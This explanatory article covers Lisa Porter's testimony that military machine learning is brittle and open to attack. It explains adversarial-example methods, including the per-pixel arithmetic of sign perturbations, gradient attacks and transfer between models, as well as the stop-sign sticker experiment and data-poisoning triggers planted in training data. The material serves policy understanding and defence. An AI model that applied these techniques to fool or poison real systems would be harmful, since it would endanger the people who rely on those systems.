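# Lisa Porter's argument that machine learning is fragile and open to adversarial attack

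## Who Lisa Porter is and where she made the argument

Lisa Porter is an American physicist and research manager who served as Deputy Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's second-highest technology post, from autumn 2018 until July 2020. While in office she argued that machine learning, the technique behind most of what people then called artificial intelligence (AI), was fragile and open to deliberate attack, and that the US military was not ready to depend on it for critical work. She still wanted more investment in military AI and quicker experiments. She made her case to Congress, whose main worry was that the country would fall behind China.

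### The terms she used

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Voice recognition on a smartphone works this way. Nobody can write down rules for how the word "Tuesday" sounds in every accent and over every kind of background noise, so engineers collect many recordings with their transcripts. The model starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, and its first outputs are mostly wrong. An automatic procedure compares each output with the transcript, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this until the outputs are mostly right.

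Training data are the examples a model learns from, which people have often labelled beforehand. Anyone who names the faces in a phone's photo album is producing training data. Commercial systems need so much labelled data that labelling is an industry. Porter reminded legislators of a newspaper report on workplaces in China where people label data all day.

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of categories. An email spam filter, for example, is a classifier with two categories. Typically the model computes a score for each category and outputs the one with the highest score. It will therefore assign a category to almost any input, even one unlike anything in its training data.

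An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Porter called this "spoofing" or "adversarial AI". She told a House subcommittee that a team at Berkeley had put tape on stop signs, and that an AI system then mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), the printed transcript of the hearing, includes the exchange. Tape like this only has to push the score for a wrong category above the score for the right one, so a human driver may still be able to read the sign. Mud might do the same by accident, but an attacker can try one pattern after another until something works.

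### Career and office

Porter studied nuclear engineering at MIT and earned a doctorate in applied physics at Stanford, then lectured at MIT while doing postdoctoral research on computer models of materials. She described the rest of her career in *Advance Policy Questions for Lisa Porter*, a Senate Armed Services Committee questionnaire for nominees. She began in government as a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, where her projects included quieter helicopters, ships with less drag, and ways of encoding speech in noisy places. She then ran aeronautics research at NASA.

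After NASA, she became the first director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. She modelled it on DARPA, and its early programmes under her covered biometrics, advanced analytics, technology forecasting, cyber offence and defence, and quantum computing. She then became president of Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, a technology company with government and commercial customers. By 2018 she was director of IQT Labs at In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that gives the intelligence agencies access to start-ups' technology.

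This background affects how much weight her views on AI should carry. The fields in which she told senators she had published include plasma physics, landmine detection and ballistic missile defence, but not machine learning. However, she had spent most of two decades deciding which technical claims deserved money, and biometrics, the recognition of people by features such as the face or fingerprint, uses classifiers.

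President Trump nominated Porter as deputy to Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA who had become the Pentagon's first Under Secretary for Research and Engineering early in 2018. The Senate confirmed her by 98 votes to 1 on 27 September 2018, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2018). Senator Paul cast the vote against. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) says she joined the department in October, while Riverside Research (2020), a research organisation whose board she had been on, says September.

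Griffin and Porter were responsible for research, development and prototyping across the department. According to an official biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Dr. Lisa J. Porter* (2018), they oversaw DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency, the Strategic Capabilities Office, the military laboratories, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which tries out commercial technology for the armed forces. When Porter described the weaknesses of machine learning, she was one of the people in charge of funding the remedies.

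On 23 June 2020 Defense News (2020) reported that Porter and Griffin had both resigned and would leave on 10 July. They explained in a letter to staff that "a private-sector opportunity has presented itself to us". The engineering society ASME reported in *Defense Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Resigns* that they went on to start a business together. By the end of August Porter was also back on the board of Riverside Research.

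### The Pentagon's AI effort in 2018

Porter arrived as the department was trying to move AI out of the laboratory and into daily use. Its best-known project, Maven, applied machine learning to drone video. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, called Maven its AI "pathfinder". In June 2018 Deputy Secretary Shanahan told Deasy's office to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to put AI into use at scale. By December the center had nearly 30 people. Deasy told the House Armed Services Committee that its two early projects were forecasting when equipment would need maintenance and helping respond to disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires. Hundreds of other projects in the department were labeled AI, though Deasy thought some were closer to business analytics. DARPA had also announced a five-year, $2 billion research campaign called AI Next.

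Congress was impatient. Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee on emerging threats, said she kept reading headlines about America's "looming defeat" in a race for AI dominance. She quoted a *Foreign Policy* article reporting that China claimed more than 20 percent of the world's AI patents and planned an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Her Democratic counterpart, James Langevin, had earlier called the Pentagon's approach "disjointed" and "ad hoc". That year's defence authorisation act ordered a review of military AI and a plan for putting it into operational use, and it created a National Security Commission on AI.

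Porter told Stefanik that "right now we are actually ahead" in AI, but conceded that the United States' lead was in danger. As evidence of the lead, she cited the strength of university research in the United States, Britain and Canada, and decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which continued even when enthusiasm for AI had collapsed.

### May 2018: trust, and praise for industry

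As a nominee, Porter first spoke about AI at her confirmation hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 May 2018. The committee heard from her and four other nominees in under two hours, so AI came up only in passing. She mentioned machine learning once in her opening remarks (*Statement of Lisa J. Porter*, 2018), in a list of technologies that adversaries were using against the United States.

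In the written questionnaire, the committee asked what role commercial companies should play in twelve areas of technology, including AI. In a three-sentence answer, Porter said the department should draw on the large commercial investments in machine learning and data analytics. But she called AI an area "where trust is necessary and challenging to attain", and said classified applications would often rely on classified training data. She concluded that government would have to do some development of its own to supplement what companies offered.

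The remark about trust is not clearly the first appearance of her later argument. In the same answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, she also spoke of trust in cyber security, microprocessors and robotics, each time to say that some sensitive work should stay under government control. For microprocessors, she meant "trusted foundries", which are chip factories that the government can vouch for. AI was the only field where she added that trust was hard to attain, and she gave no reason. The point about classified data is easier to follow, since a company cannot train a model on images that its engineers have no clearance to see.

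Another of her answers comes closer to the idea of adversarial attack. Asked how the Pentagon could make better use of commercial technology, Porter proposed red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. The department could then repair those weaknesses in its own systems or exploit them in an adversary's. She was talking about new technologies in general, not AI specifically. She also did not name AI when the committee asked for her highest technical priorities, although her list of near-term opportunities included data analytics.

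At the hearing, Porter was openly enthusiastic about AI. When Senator Jack Reed asked how to start a "national Manhattan Project" for AI, she replied that the private sector was "frankly crushing it in many aspects of the machine learning domain". She thought the difficulty was getting those companies to work on military problems as well as their own. She told Senator Tim Kaine that she had recently seen research in which AI, combined with fields such as cybersecurity or biotechnology, produced very powerful solutions.

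When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Porter to say more about AI, she began by narrowing the term to the part people were excited about, "what I would call machine learning". She described this as training machines on data to do things faster than people can, such as detecting objects in images. She was concerned about China's spending and agreed to press for more American investment, so long as it focused on problems of military relevance. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2018), she says nothing about models being brittle or spoofed.

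Porter was not cautious by temperament. She told Senator Joni Ernst that "risk aversion and innovation cannot coexist," and she advised engineers who kept perfecting a technology in the laboratory to "stop polishing the apple" and get it out to users. But she also said that sound science and engineering should guide the experiments, and her later criticism of machine learning grew out of that condition.

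### December 2018 and June 2019: the argument in public

Porter made the argument on 11 December 2018, about ten weeks after her confirmation, before Stefanik's subcommittee. It had called her and Deasy to explain how the Pentagon was organising its AI work and what research it was funding. Porter said there had been "a significant amount of hype and confusion" about the state of the art, and she named the weaknesses that the rest of her case depends on: systems might not suit uses they were not tuned for, needed enormous amounts of labelled data, did badly on unfamiliar inputs, could not explain their results, and were open to spoofing.

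Porter presented her call for scientific rigour as the position of Griffin's office, so it was a statement of policy as well as a personal view. Her side of the department did research, while Deasy's new centre existed to get existing tools into use, so describing AI as full of unsolved research problems also supported her own budget. But Deasy, sitting beside her, disputed none of it, and outsiders can test each of the weaknesses she described.

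Her third audience was at the GEOINT Symposium, a large annual meeting for people who produce and use satellite imagery and other geographic intelligence. Many of them wanted to buy or sell AI tools. In a keynote on 4 June 2019, Porter urged them to start with a problem and then ask whether AI suited it. "AI is a bit of a shiny object," she said, as quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *Activating AI* (2019), adding that people who own a hammer go looking for nails.

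The bluntest version of her view comes from a reporter's paraphrase of this speech. The reporter, writing for MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, said that AI "isn't ready for prime time" in critical defence applications and probably would not be for some time. Porter's quoted words are milder. She said that what helps most is "a well-structured problem that is suitable to AI". The paraphrase may well be fair, since it fits what she had told Congress six months earlier, but we can't tell from it how strongly she put the point or which applications she counted as critical.

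The December hearing is the better source for her exact meaning. The transcript includes her opening remarks and her answers to questions. She also submitted a written text, the *Statement by Dr Lisa Porter* (2018), which starts with the same reminder that AI "is not a new thing". She made all of these statements between May 2018 and June 2019, when the systems she had in mind were mostly classifiers and other narrow prediction tools.

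## Why she held that machine learning is fragile

Porter listed several separate weaknesses in machine learning, some of which affect a model even when nobody is interfering with it, and others that matter only if an enemy is trying to make it fail. She set out most of them in her written statement for the December 2018 hearing, *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications* (2018). She wrote that machine learning systems were narrow and brittle, needed people to label huge amounts of data, could not explain their outputs, and were open to spoofing. She also mentioned how much computing power they needed, which is more a matter of cost than of fragility. In June 2019 she added that developers had trouble reproducing consistent results and that the systems lacked built-in security. According to MeriTalk, she called the combination a "very big problem"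 for vital military uses.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, had already made similar complaints to the Pentagon in its review of the field, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the group said that progress in AI had not "systematically addressed" ordinary engineering concerns, including reliability, "fragility" and "attackability".

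### Narrow systems and hand-labelled data

A narrow system does one task and can't transfer what it has learned to another. Porter pointed out that an older kind of AI had the same limitation. Programmers wrote the rules by hand for the "expert systems" that grew out of early DARPA research, and these systems, such as tax preparation software, worked only within their own small field. With machine learning, people had to prepare examples instead of writing rules.

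Her example was ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition. Over two years, a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li employed more than 50,000 online workers in 167 countries to label about 15 million images.

The armed forces would struggle to repeat this, because they can't send classified images to 50,000 strangers and they have few images of some objects. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news article about a military test, companies developing self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from many angles and in all conditions, but such pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get.

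### Brittleness and distribution shift

Porter wrote that algorithms trained on a collection of 15 million images performed impressively on similar pictures but not on different kinds, such as satellite imagery. This problem is called distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

Training favours any pattern that reduces errors on the training examples, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere. In ordinary photographs, cars usually have visible wheels and stand on a road in the lower part of the frame. In satellite images, a car is a small rectangle that may point in any direction. A model that relied on wheels to recognise cars can no longer do so, and its training did not prepare it for images without them.

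*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in overhead imagery. Three of the eight authors worked at In-Q-Tel, Porter's former employer. The study used 27 images of the same area around Atlanta, which a satellite took within five minutes on a single pass. The buildings, season and weather were therefore the same, and the images differed mainly in viewing angle. Experts had outlined 126,747 buildings for the models to find.

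The question mattered in practice. After Hurricane Maria, the first clear high-resolution satellite image of San Juan was taken at an angle of almost 52 degrees from vertical, while most public training images were taken from nearly straight above.

The researchers trained a model called TernausNet on one range of angles at a time and tested it on the others. They scored it from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed buildings and false alarms.

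| Angle of the test images | Model trained on near-overhead images | Model trained on images from the same range as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Near overhead (up to 25°) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Off-angle (25° to 40°) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Steep (40° or more) | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Distribution shift explains part, but not all, of the fall from 0.59 to 0.04. Steep images are harder for any model, because tall buildings hide others and shadows change, and even the model trained on them scored only 0.27. The fairer comparison is between 0.27 and 0.04, and by that measure the model still lost most of the performance it could have had because the angle was unfamiliar. To check whether the lower resolution of steep images caused the drop, the researchers reduced every image to the same resolution, and the average score barely changed.

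The models did even worse when tested on a different city. A model trained on images of Atlanta from all the angles scored 0.68 on near-overhead images of Atlanta but 0.01 on images of Las Vegas. A model trained on Las Vegas scored 0.62 there and 0.00 in Atlanta. This is stronger evidence than Porter's own example, because these models were trained on satellite images and still failed on other satellite images.

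However, the size of the loss varies a great deal. Weir and colleagues found that a general-purpose model, Mask R-CNN, lost less performance at unfamiliar angles than TernausNet, although its scores were lower overall. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used set of tests for distribution shift, uses datasets chosen for their large drops in performance and leaves out others where a real change of conditions did little harm. So Porter was right that a model may fail badly on unfamiliar data, but nobody can say how badly without testing it on that data. The problem persists. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained in the standard way, lost about nine percentage points of accuracy when the period and region changed.

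### No reasons given, and results that may not repeat

Brittleness would be less dangerous if a model gave a warning when it was likely to be wrong. In the Air Force test mentioned above, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in late 2021, the developers gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. They then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. We have only Simpson's brief account, and since several conditions changed at once, we can't tell which caused the errors.

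A classifier can be falsely confident about unfamiliar images because it computes its confidence from the same scores it uses to choose a category. Training raises the correct category's score on the training examples, but it does not necessarily teach the model to give low scores to unfamiliar images.

The model also can't give users reasons for its output. A large network produces that output through millions of multiplications and additions. Engineers can inspect every one and still not find a reason that an analyst could check, such as "this vehicle has a launch rail". If the model has learned to recognise launchers by the clearings they usually park in, it will seem accurate until the enemy parks them elsewhere. This is why Porter said that systems which can't explain their outputs are "hard to trust".

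She thought the problem affected commercial systems as well as military ones. At the hearing, she told Representative Rick Larsen that people would stop using a film recommendation system if its suggestions made no sense to them, so companies had their own reasons to work on such weaknesses. But she expected companies to neglect some of the harder problems, or those that didn't matter to their markets.

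Her later point about reproducibility is less clear, because the reports of her speech don't define the term. She may have meant that two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting numbers are arbitrary. *Chaos Is a LADDER* trained its standard satellite classifier five times, and the classifier's accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point overall and about two in the region where it did worst.

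Porter probably had a broader concern, which was whether customers can check a supplier's results. She told companies to be open about their data sources and algorithms and to show how their products gave repeatable results. Trajectory Magazine reported her view that transparency leads to reproducibility, and reproducibility to trust. Others were asking for the same thing. On the day Porter testified in Washington, US intelligence officials and researchers were meeting in Berkeley to discuss attacks on machine learning. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019) summarises the talks. Ruzena Bajcsy, a Berkeley roboticist, told the meeting that safety-critical systems must behave repeatably and that users need to know the systems' performance limits.

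### Why tiny changes can fool a classifier

Unlike the problems described so far, spoofing requires an enemy, whose changes can be too small for people to notice. A simple classifier shows how this is possible.

Suppose the classifier's task is to detect a missile launcher in an aerial image. The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed number called a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the output is "launcher". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one image of a launcher is +1.5.

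An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.02, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the score by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5, and the output becomes "no launcher". A change of 0.02 is only about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

The attack works because every change moves the score in the same direction. If the attacker chose the directions at random, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, and the total would typically move by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still be fooled by an attacker.

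The effect of an attack also grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the score moves by the size of the change to each pixel, times the average size of the weights, times the number of pixels. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the attack above would move the score by only 0.02. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change per pixel that exactly reverses a score, which is twice the score divided by the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Here that is 3 divided by 100, so a change of 0.03 per pixel would turn +1.5 into −1.5. The altered image must still show a launcher, or the classifier's new answer would be correct.

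The systems Porter was worried about were mostly deep neural networks, which have many layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them. A pixel in these networks has no single fixed weight, but an attacker with a copy of the network can still calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter would increase or reduce the network's error. Developers use much the same calculation in training. The attacker then makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever increases the error.

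Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that misread about 1 percent of handwritten digits. Under attack it misread 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. The attack made fairly large changes, of a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read such digits. Altering a colour photograph by about the smallest amount the image format can record was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. Training on randomly altered digits gave almost no protection, but training on attacked digits cut the error rate under attack to 17.9 percent.

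Such attacks soon became cheap. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes one that used published methods and a free computing service to alter a photograph of a building at Georgetown University. The classifier had labelled the building a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes to the photograph that are hard to see, it labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

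Researchers disagree about why deep networks are so vulnerable, though Porter's argument depends only on the fact that the attacks work. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the networks were too close to linear, so that small changes add up much as they do in the example above. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this explanation, because the networks it tested behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival theory, in which networks rely on features that help to predict the right label but that tiny changes can reverse. The linear example therefore shows how small changes can have a large effect, but perhaps not what goes wrong inside a deep network.

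Different models often make the same mistakes, which also helps an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one altered image will often fool several models, even ones with different designs and training data. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the same pattern and adds that many defences work only against particular attacks. An enemy who can't steal a military model may still be able to build a similar one and practise attacks on it.

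### The stop sign experiment

Porter's stop sign story comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), which appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2018. They wanted to know whether an attack could work in the physical world, where a camera captures a sign from changing distances and angles and an attacker can't alter the background.

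The researchers attacked LISA-CNN, a small classifier they had built themselves. It sorted pictures of American road signs into 17 types and was right 91 percent of the time on its test images. They searched for one pattern that would push the output towards "Speed Limit 45" across many views of a stop sign. They confined the pattern to a few patches so that it would pass for graffiti, and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce. Then they printed the patches and stuck them on a real sign.

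In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The black and white stickers made the classifier read "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures, though sometimes by a small margin. In one picture, it gave the speed limit 39 percent and the stop sign 30 percent. A different design, resembling ordinary graffiti, succeeded in two thirds of the pictures. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone camera to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour. The black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8 percent of the video frames they sampled. When the sign had no stickers, the classifier recognised it every time.

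Porter told Congress that "a team at Berkeley" had done this, but only two of the nine authors were there. The others were at the University of Michigan (including the first author), the University of Washington, and Samsung Research America with Stony Brook University.

A more important difference from her account is that the car in the experiment only carried the camera. The researchers cut the sign out of each frame by hand before giving it to the classifier, and they had full access to the classifier's inner workings. When they cropped less carefully, the attack's success rate fell to about 70 percent. Porter introduced the story as one that people working on self-driving cars had noticed, and then referred only to "the AI system", so a listener could easily have concluded that a self-driving car had misread the sign.

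Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, thought this mattered greatly because a car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a whole street scene before labelling it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Detectors draw slightly different boxes around a sign from one frame to the next, which may disrupt a carefully placed pattern.

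Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, and Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method also fooled detectors. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that it could make a moving Tesla veer, which is much closer to what Porter's audience probably imagined. But a fooled model need not cause a crash. Lohn points out that a car that misreads a stop sign might still brake because its radar has detected crossing traffic. The experiment Porter cited proved that a physical attack on a classifier could work, but her remark that people could spoof AI systems "pretty easily" went further than this evidence.

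### Poisoned data and missing security

An enemy can attack a finished model by putting stickers on a sign, but can also tamper with the data used to train it. Porter raised this second kind of attack when Representative James Langevin asked about the integrity of data. She told the House Armed Services Committee that once people understand how important training data are, "they are going to try to mess with your data", and the developer would then be "training on the wrong thing".

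This attack, called data poisoning, works because the training procedure can't distinguish patterns the developers want from patterns an enemy has planted. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of launchers with a certain mark painted on the roof, all labelled as lorries. A model trained on them may learn that the mark means "lorry". It can still do well in ordinary tests, where the mark doesn't appear, and fail only when the enemy paints the mark on real launchers.

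Lohn gives an example in which nobody needs to tamper with the finished system. A manufacturer uses a model to predict how many parts and supplies each of its sites will need. An attacker falsifies the past records to show that whenever more than 10,000 screws went to Kazakhstan, Syria got only half its usual tank oil the following month. From then on, the attacker can cause an oil shortage in Syria by sending extra screws to Kazakhstan.

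Attackers can change training data by breaking into a server, but they don't always need to. Developers often start from public datasets that outsiders can alter. An attacker can also release harmless programs that resemble a planned piece of malware, so that an antivirus model learns to treat such programs as safe. The dependence on labelled data that Porter criticised as expensive is therefore also a security problem, because attackers could tamper with any outside source of images or labels.

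MeriTalk did not report what Porter meant by a lack of built-in security features, but her testimony gives some idea. She said that AI means little apart from the larger system around it, and that careless integration could open new vulnerabilities. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a model's weaknesses are spread across all its parameters, and Lohn notes that developers often can't patch them in the usual way. By studying a model's answers, an attacker may also be able to copy the model or learn about its training data, which is serious if those data are classified.

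### Unreliable and attackable

Porter's claims about narrowness, brittleness and inconsistent results support the conclusion that machine learning is unreliable, even when no one is attacking it. Her claims about spoofing, poisoning and weak security support a different conclusion, that it is open to attack. The need for labelled data supports both, because a model can make mistakes when examples are missing or when an attacker has planted misleading ones. The lack of explanations makes both kinds of failure harder to notice.

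Evidence about a model's reliability doesn't show how easily an attacker can fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent, which rose to 99 percent under attack. The first figure was a good measure of reliability, but it was an average over ordinary digits, and an attacker doesn't choose ordinary digits. Similarly, a model's failure in a new city doesn't show that it is easy to spoof.

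Many commercial users can concentrate on reliability. A company that sorts holiday photographs has plenty of typical examples, and few people would gain much by fooling it. Armed forces have neither advantage. Langevin observed at the same hearing that the United States develops and tests its forces almost entirely at home but fights mostly abroad, so a shift in the data is close to certain. Military opponents also have strong reasons to interfere. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) described the Pentagon's worry that enemies could make its systems detect targets that don't exist or miss ones that do.

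The Pentagon was meanwhile planning to rely more on machine learning. An article in War on the Rocks described the Pentagon's aim of using it to quickly combine large amounts of data from different sources and so speed up decisions. Faster decisions would leave people less time to catch mistakes.

In war the two problems also overlap. An enemy who knows that a model is brittle may be able to fool it by moving launchers into a type of terrain missing from the training data, or by covering them with unfamiliar netting, without calculating a change for every pixel. If the model then misses a launcher without giving a reason, its users won't know whether they need more training data or have been attacked.

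## What she concluded for testing, fielding and trust

Porter wanted the armed forces to keep experimenting with machine learning, but not to rely on it until they had evidence that it worked for the intended task. She gave buyers checks to make before they adopted a system. She looked to research, much of it at DARPA, to fix the weaknesses that careful buying could not.

### Her steps for adopting AI

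Porter set out most of the checks in her June 2019 keynote. She told buyers to start by picking a problem that suits AI and to study it with the people who already work on it, Trajectory Magazine reported. Otherwise a developer may speed up the wrong task. For example, if analysts lose most of their time waiting for satellite images to arrive, a program that reads images faster will hardly help them.

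Next, buyers should find out whether anyone can supply the right training data. A problem that suits machine learning may still fail this check if pictures of the object are scarce or secret.

They should then choose a metric, a number that measures success at the actual mission, and use it to measure how well the present method works. Porter gave the advice about the present method in her written statement to Congress in December 2018. She complained that often nobody had benchmarked existing systems, so nobody knew what performance to aim for or whether the improvement would be worth the cost. A program that finds 90 of every 100 missile launchers could be well worth buying if analysts now find 60, but if they already find 95, it is worth buying only if it saves them a lot of time.

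Before adoption, suppliers must also be open about their methods and show that others can reproduce their results. Porter said in the keynote that without validated and reproducible results, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "cannot use them".

This order saves money because each check can end a project before the expensive work begins. But buyers may have to go back a step. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the JAIC in 2022, learned from its own testing that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system", according to its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*.

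### Cats, missile launchers and the choice of metric

Porter explained the choice of metric by comparing a search for cats with a search for missile launchers. Someone searching the web for pictures of cats wants every result to contain a cat, and doesn't mind if the search engine leaves out millions of other cat pictures. That search needs high precision, which is the share of results that are correct. Someone searching for missile launchers wants to find them all, and so needs high recall, which is the share of real launchers that the system finds.

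Porter gave no figures, but an invented example shows the difference. Suppose satellites have taken 10,000 images of an area, 100 of which show launchers, and the armed forces can choose between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 60 | 400 |
| Flagged images that show launchers | 57 | 98 |
| False alarms | 3 | 302 |
| Launcher images missed | 43 | 2 |
| Precision | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% | 98 ÷ 400 = 24.5% |
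| Recall | 57 ÷ 100 = 57% | 98 ÷ 100 = 98% |

By Porter's reasoning, B is the better choice. She wrote that she might accept some false alarms "as long as I do not miss any launchers". An analyst can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the image, but nobody will look again at the 43 launcher images that A missed.

Yet A scores higher than B on several common measures. It classifies 99.5 percent of the images correctly, while B manages only 97 percent. Even a program that never flagged anything would beat B, with 99 percent, because 9,900 of the images contain no launcher. A also has a higher F1, the combined score used in the satellite study described earlier, at 0.71 to B's 0.39. A developer who aimed for a high score on any of these measures could deliver A in good faith.

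Analysts have more work with B than with A. They have to check 400 images, three quarters of which show nothing of interest. At a minute per image, that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, compared with an hour for A. B still saves a great deal of work, since checking all 10,000 images without any system would take about 167 hours.

B finds 41 more launcher images than A but produces 299 more false alarms, or about seven for each extra image found. That is a good trade if a false alarm takes a minute of an analyst's time, but it may be a terrible one if each alarm sends out an aircraft, or if a missile is launched before anyone checks the alarm. Choosing B therefore assumes that people will review what it flags.

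Precision also depends on how rare the launchers are. If only 10 of the 10,000 images showed launchers and B made mistakes at the same rates as before, it would find nearly all 10 but raise about 305 false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 3 percent, and analysts who had dismissed 30 empty images in a row might also dismiss an image that does show a launcher. A test set with many launchers can hide this problem.

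A and B could be the same model with different settings. Lowering the score at which a classifier raises an alarm usually helps it find more launchers but also causes more false alarms. Choosing that score is a military decision because it depends on how much harm a missed launcher would do, which a supplier can't know unless the buyer explains the mission.

### Not ready for critical missions

In the same keynote, Porter judged that AI was not ready for critical defence work. The best-known wording of this judgement is a reporter's, but Trajectory Magazine quoted her making the similar point that, without more research, the Pentagon would never "truly rely on these algorithms in mission-critical applications".

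She did not apply this judgement to every military use. In her written statement, she praised a six-month trial in which a supplier to commercial airlines forecast maintenance needs for the E-3 Sentry, a radar surveillance aircraft. The DIU and the JAIC were already extending it to other aircraft and to the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. Mechanics can check a maintenance forecast by inspecting the part, and no opponent is trying to make the forecast wrong. An opponent hiding missile launchers does try to deceive the system searching for them, and the system's users may not learn that it missed a launcher until the missile arrives.

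Porter also worried that enthusiasm for AI led people to mistake a successful trial for a useful product. "A pilot is not adoption," she told the audience. According to Trajectory Magazine, she thought most developers were so intent on demonstrating new technology that they had not worked out how to integrate it. A trial can run for a few months on carefully chosen data, with the developer's engineers on hand. In daily use, other people have to run the model on older computer systems, supply it with new data and notice when its performance drops. Porter called the move from those older systems a "very hard, heavy lift".

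She also warned that companies that couldn't explain why their product worked might win a trial, but that "people who try to take short cuts get caught in pilot purgatory". According to MeriTalk, she meant that they would be unlikely to win the larger contracts that follow a successful trial.

Porter also advised engineers to stop perfecting things in the laboratory and get them to users. She wanted early trials because they expose faults, and she objected only when people treated a trial as proof that they could depend on the system.

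### Securing the system around the model

Porter thought testing a model by itself was not enough, because its users depend on everything connected to it. She told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had to take "a system-level approach", as with any other technology.

A program that searches for launchers, for example, needs a satellite, a network to carry the images, an archive of labelled examples, and a screen where analysts see the results. An enemy who gets into the archive can corrupt the next version of the model. One who gets into the network can replace the images, and one who controls the screen can hide the alarms. The model could pass every accuracy test while the system remained open to all of these attacks.

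Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, made the same distinction in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event. He said that AI systems are software, so they have the usual weaknesses of software as well as those specific to machine learning. However, other parts of the system, such as a second sensor or an alert analyst, may catch what the model misses.

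### The research she backed

To address the weaknesses in the models themselves, Porter pointed Congress to AI Next, DARPA's campaign to move beyond the machine learning of the time. She said DARPA would spend $2 billion on it over five years, or roughly $400 million a year, and called this "a reasonable investment level".

DARPA (2018) announced the campaign on 7 September, almost three weeks before the Senate confirmed Porter, so she had not created it. The money covered existing programmes as well as new ones. DARPA's reasons for the campaign included several of the weaknesses that she later listed for Congress, so her argument was close to the agency's established view. By March 2024, DARPA had invested more than $2 billion through AI Next, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

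Porter was proudest of AI Exploration, which DARPA had set up to fund risky ideas quickly. Researchers had 18 months to show whether an idea was feasible. She told the committee that within 90 days of announcing one topic, DARPA had made 16 awards of about $1 million each. The awards were for work on building physics into machine learning models so that they would need less data and be less brittle.

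The example of a thrown ball shows why this might work. A model that learns only from examples must train on many throws before it can predict where a ball will land, while a model that already contains the law of gravity needs little more than the ball's starting speed and direction. The second model should also make better predictions for throws unlike any it was trained on, because gravity will be the same.

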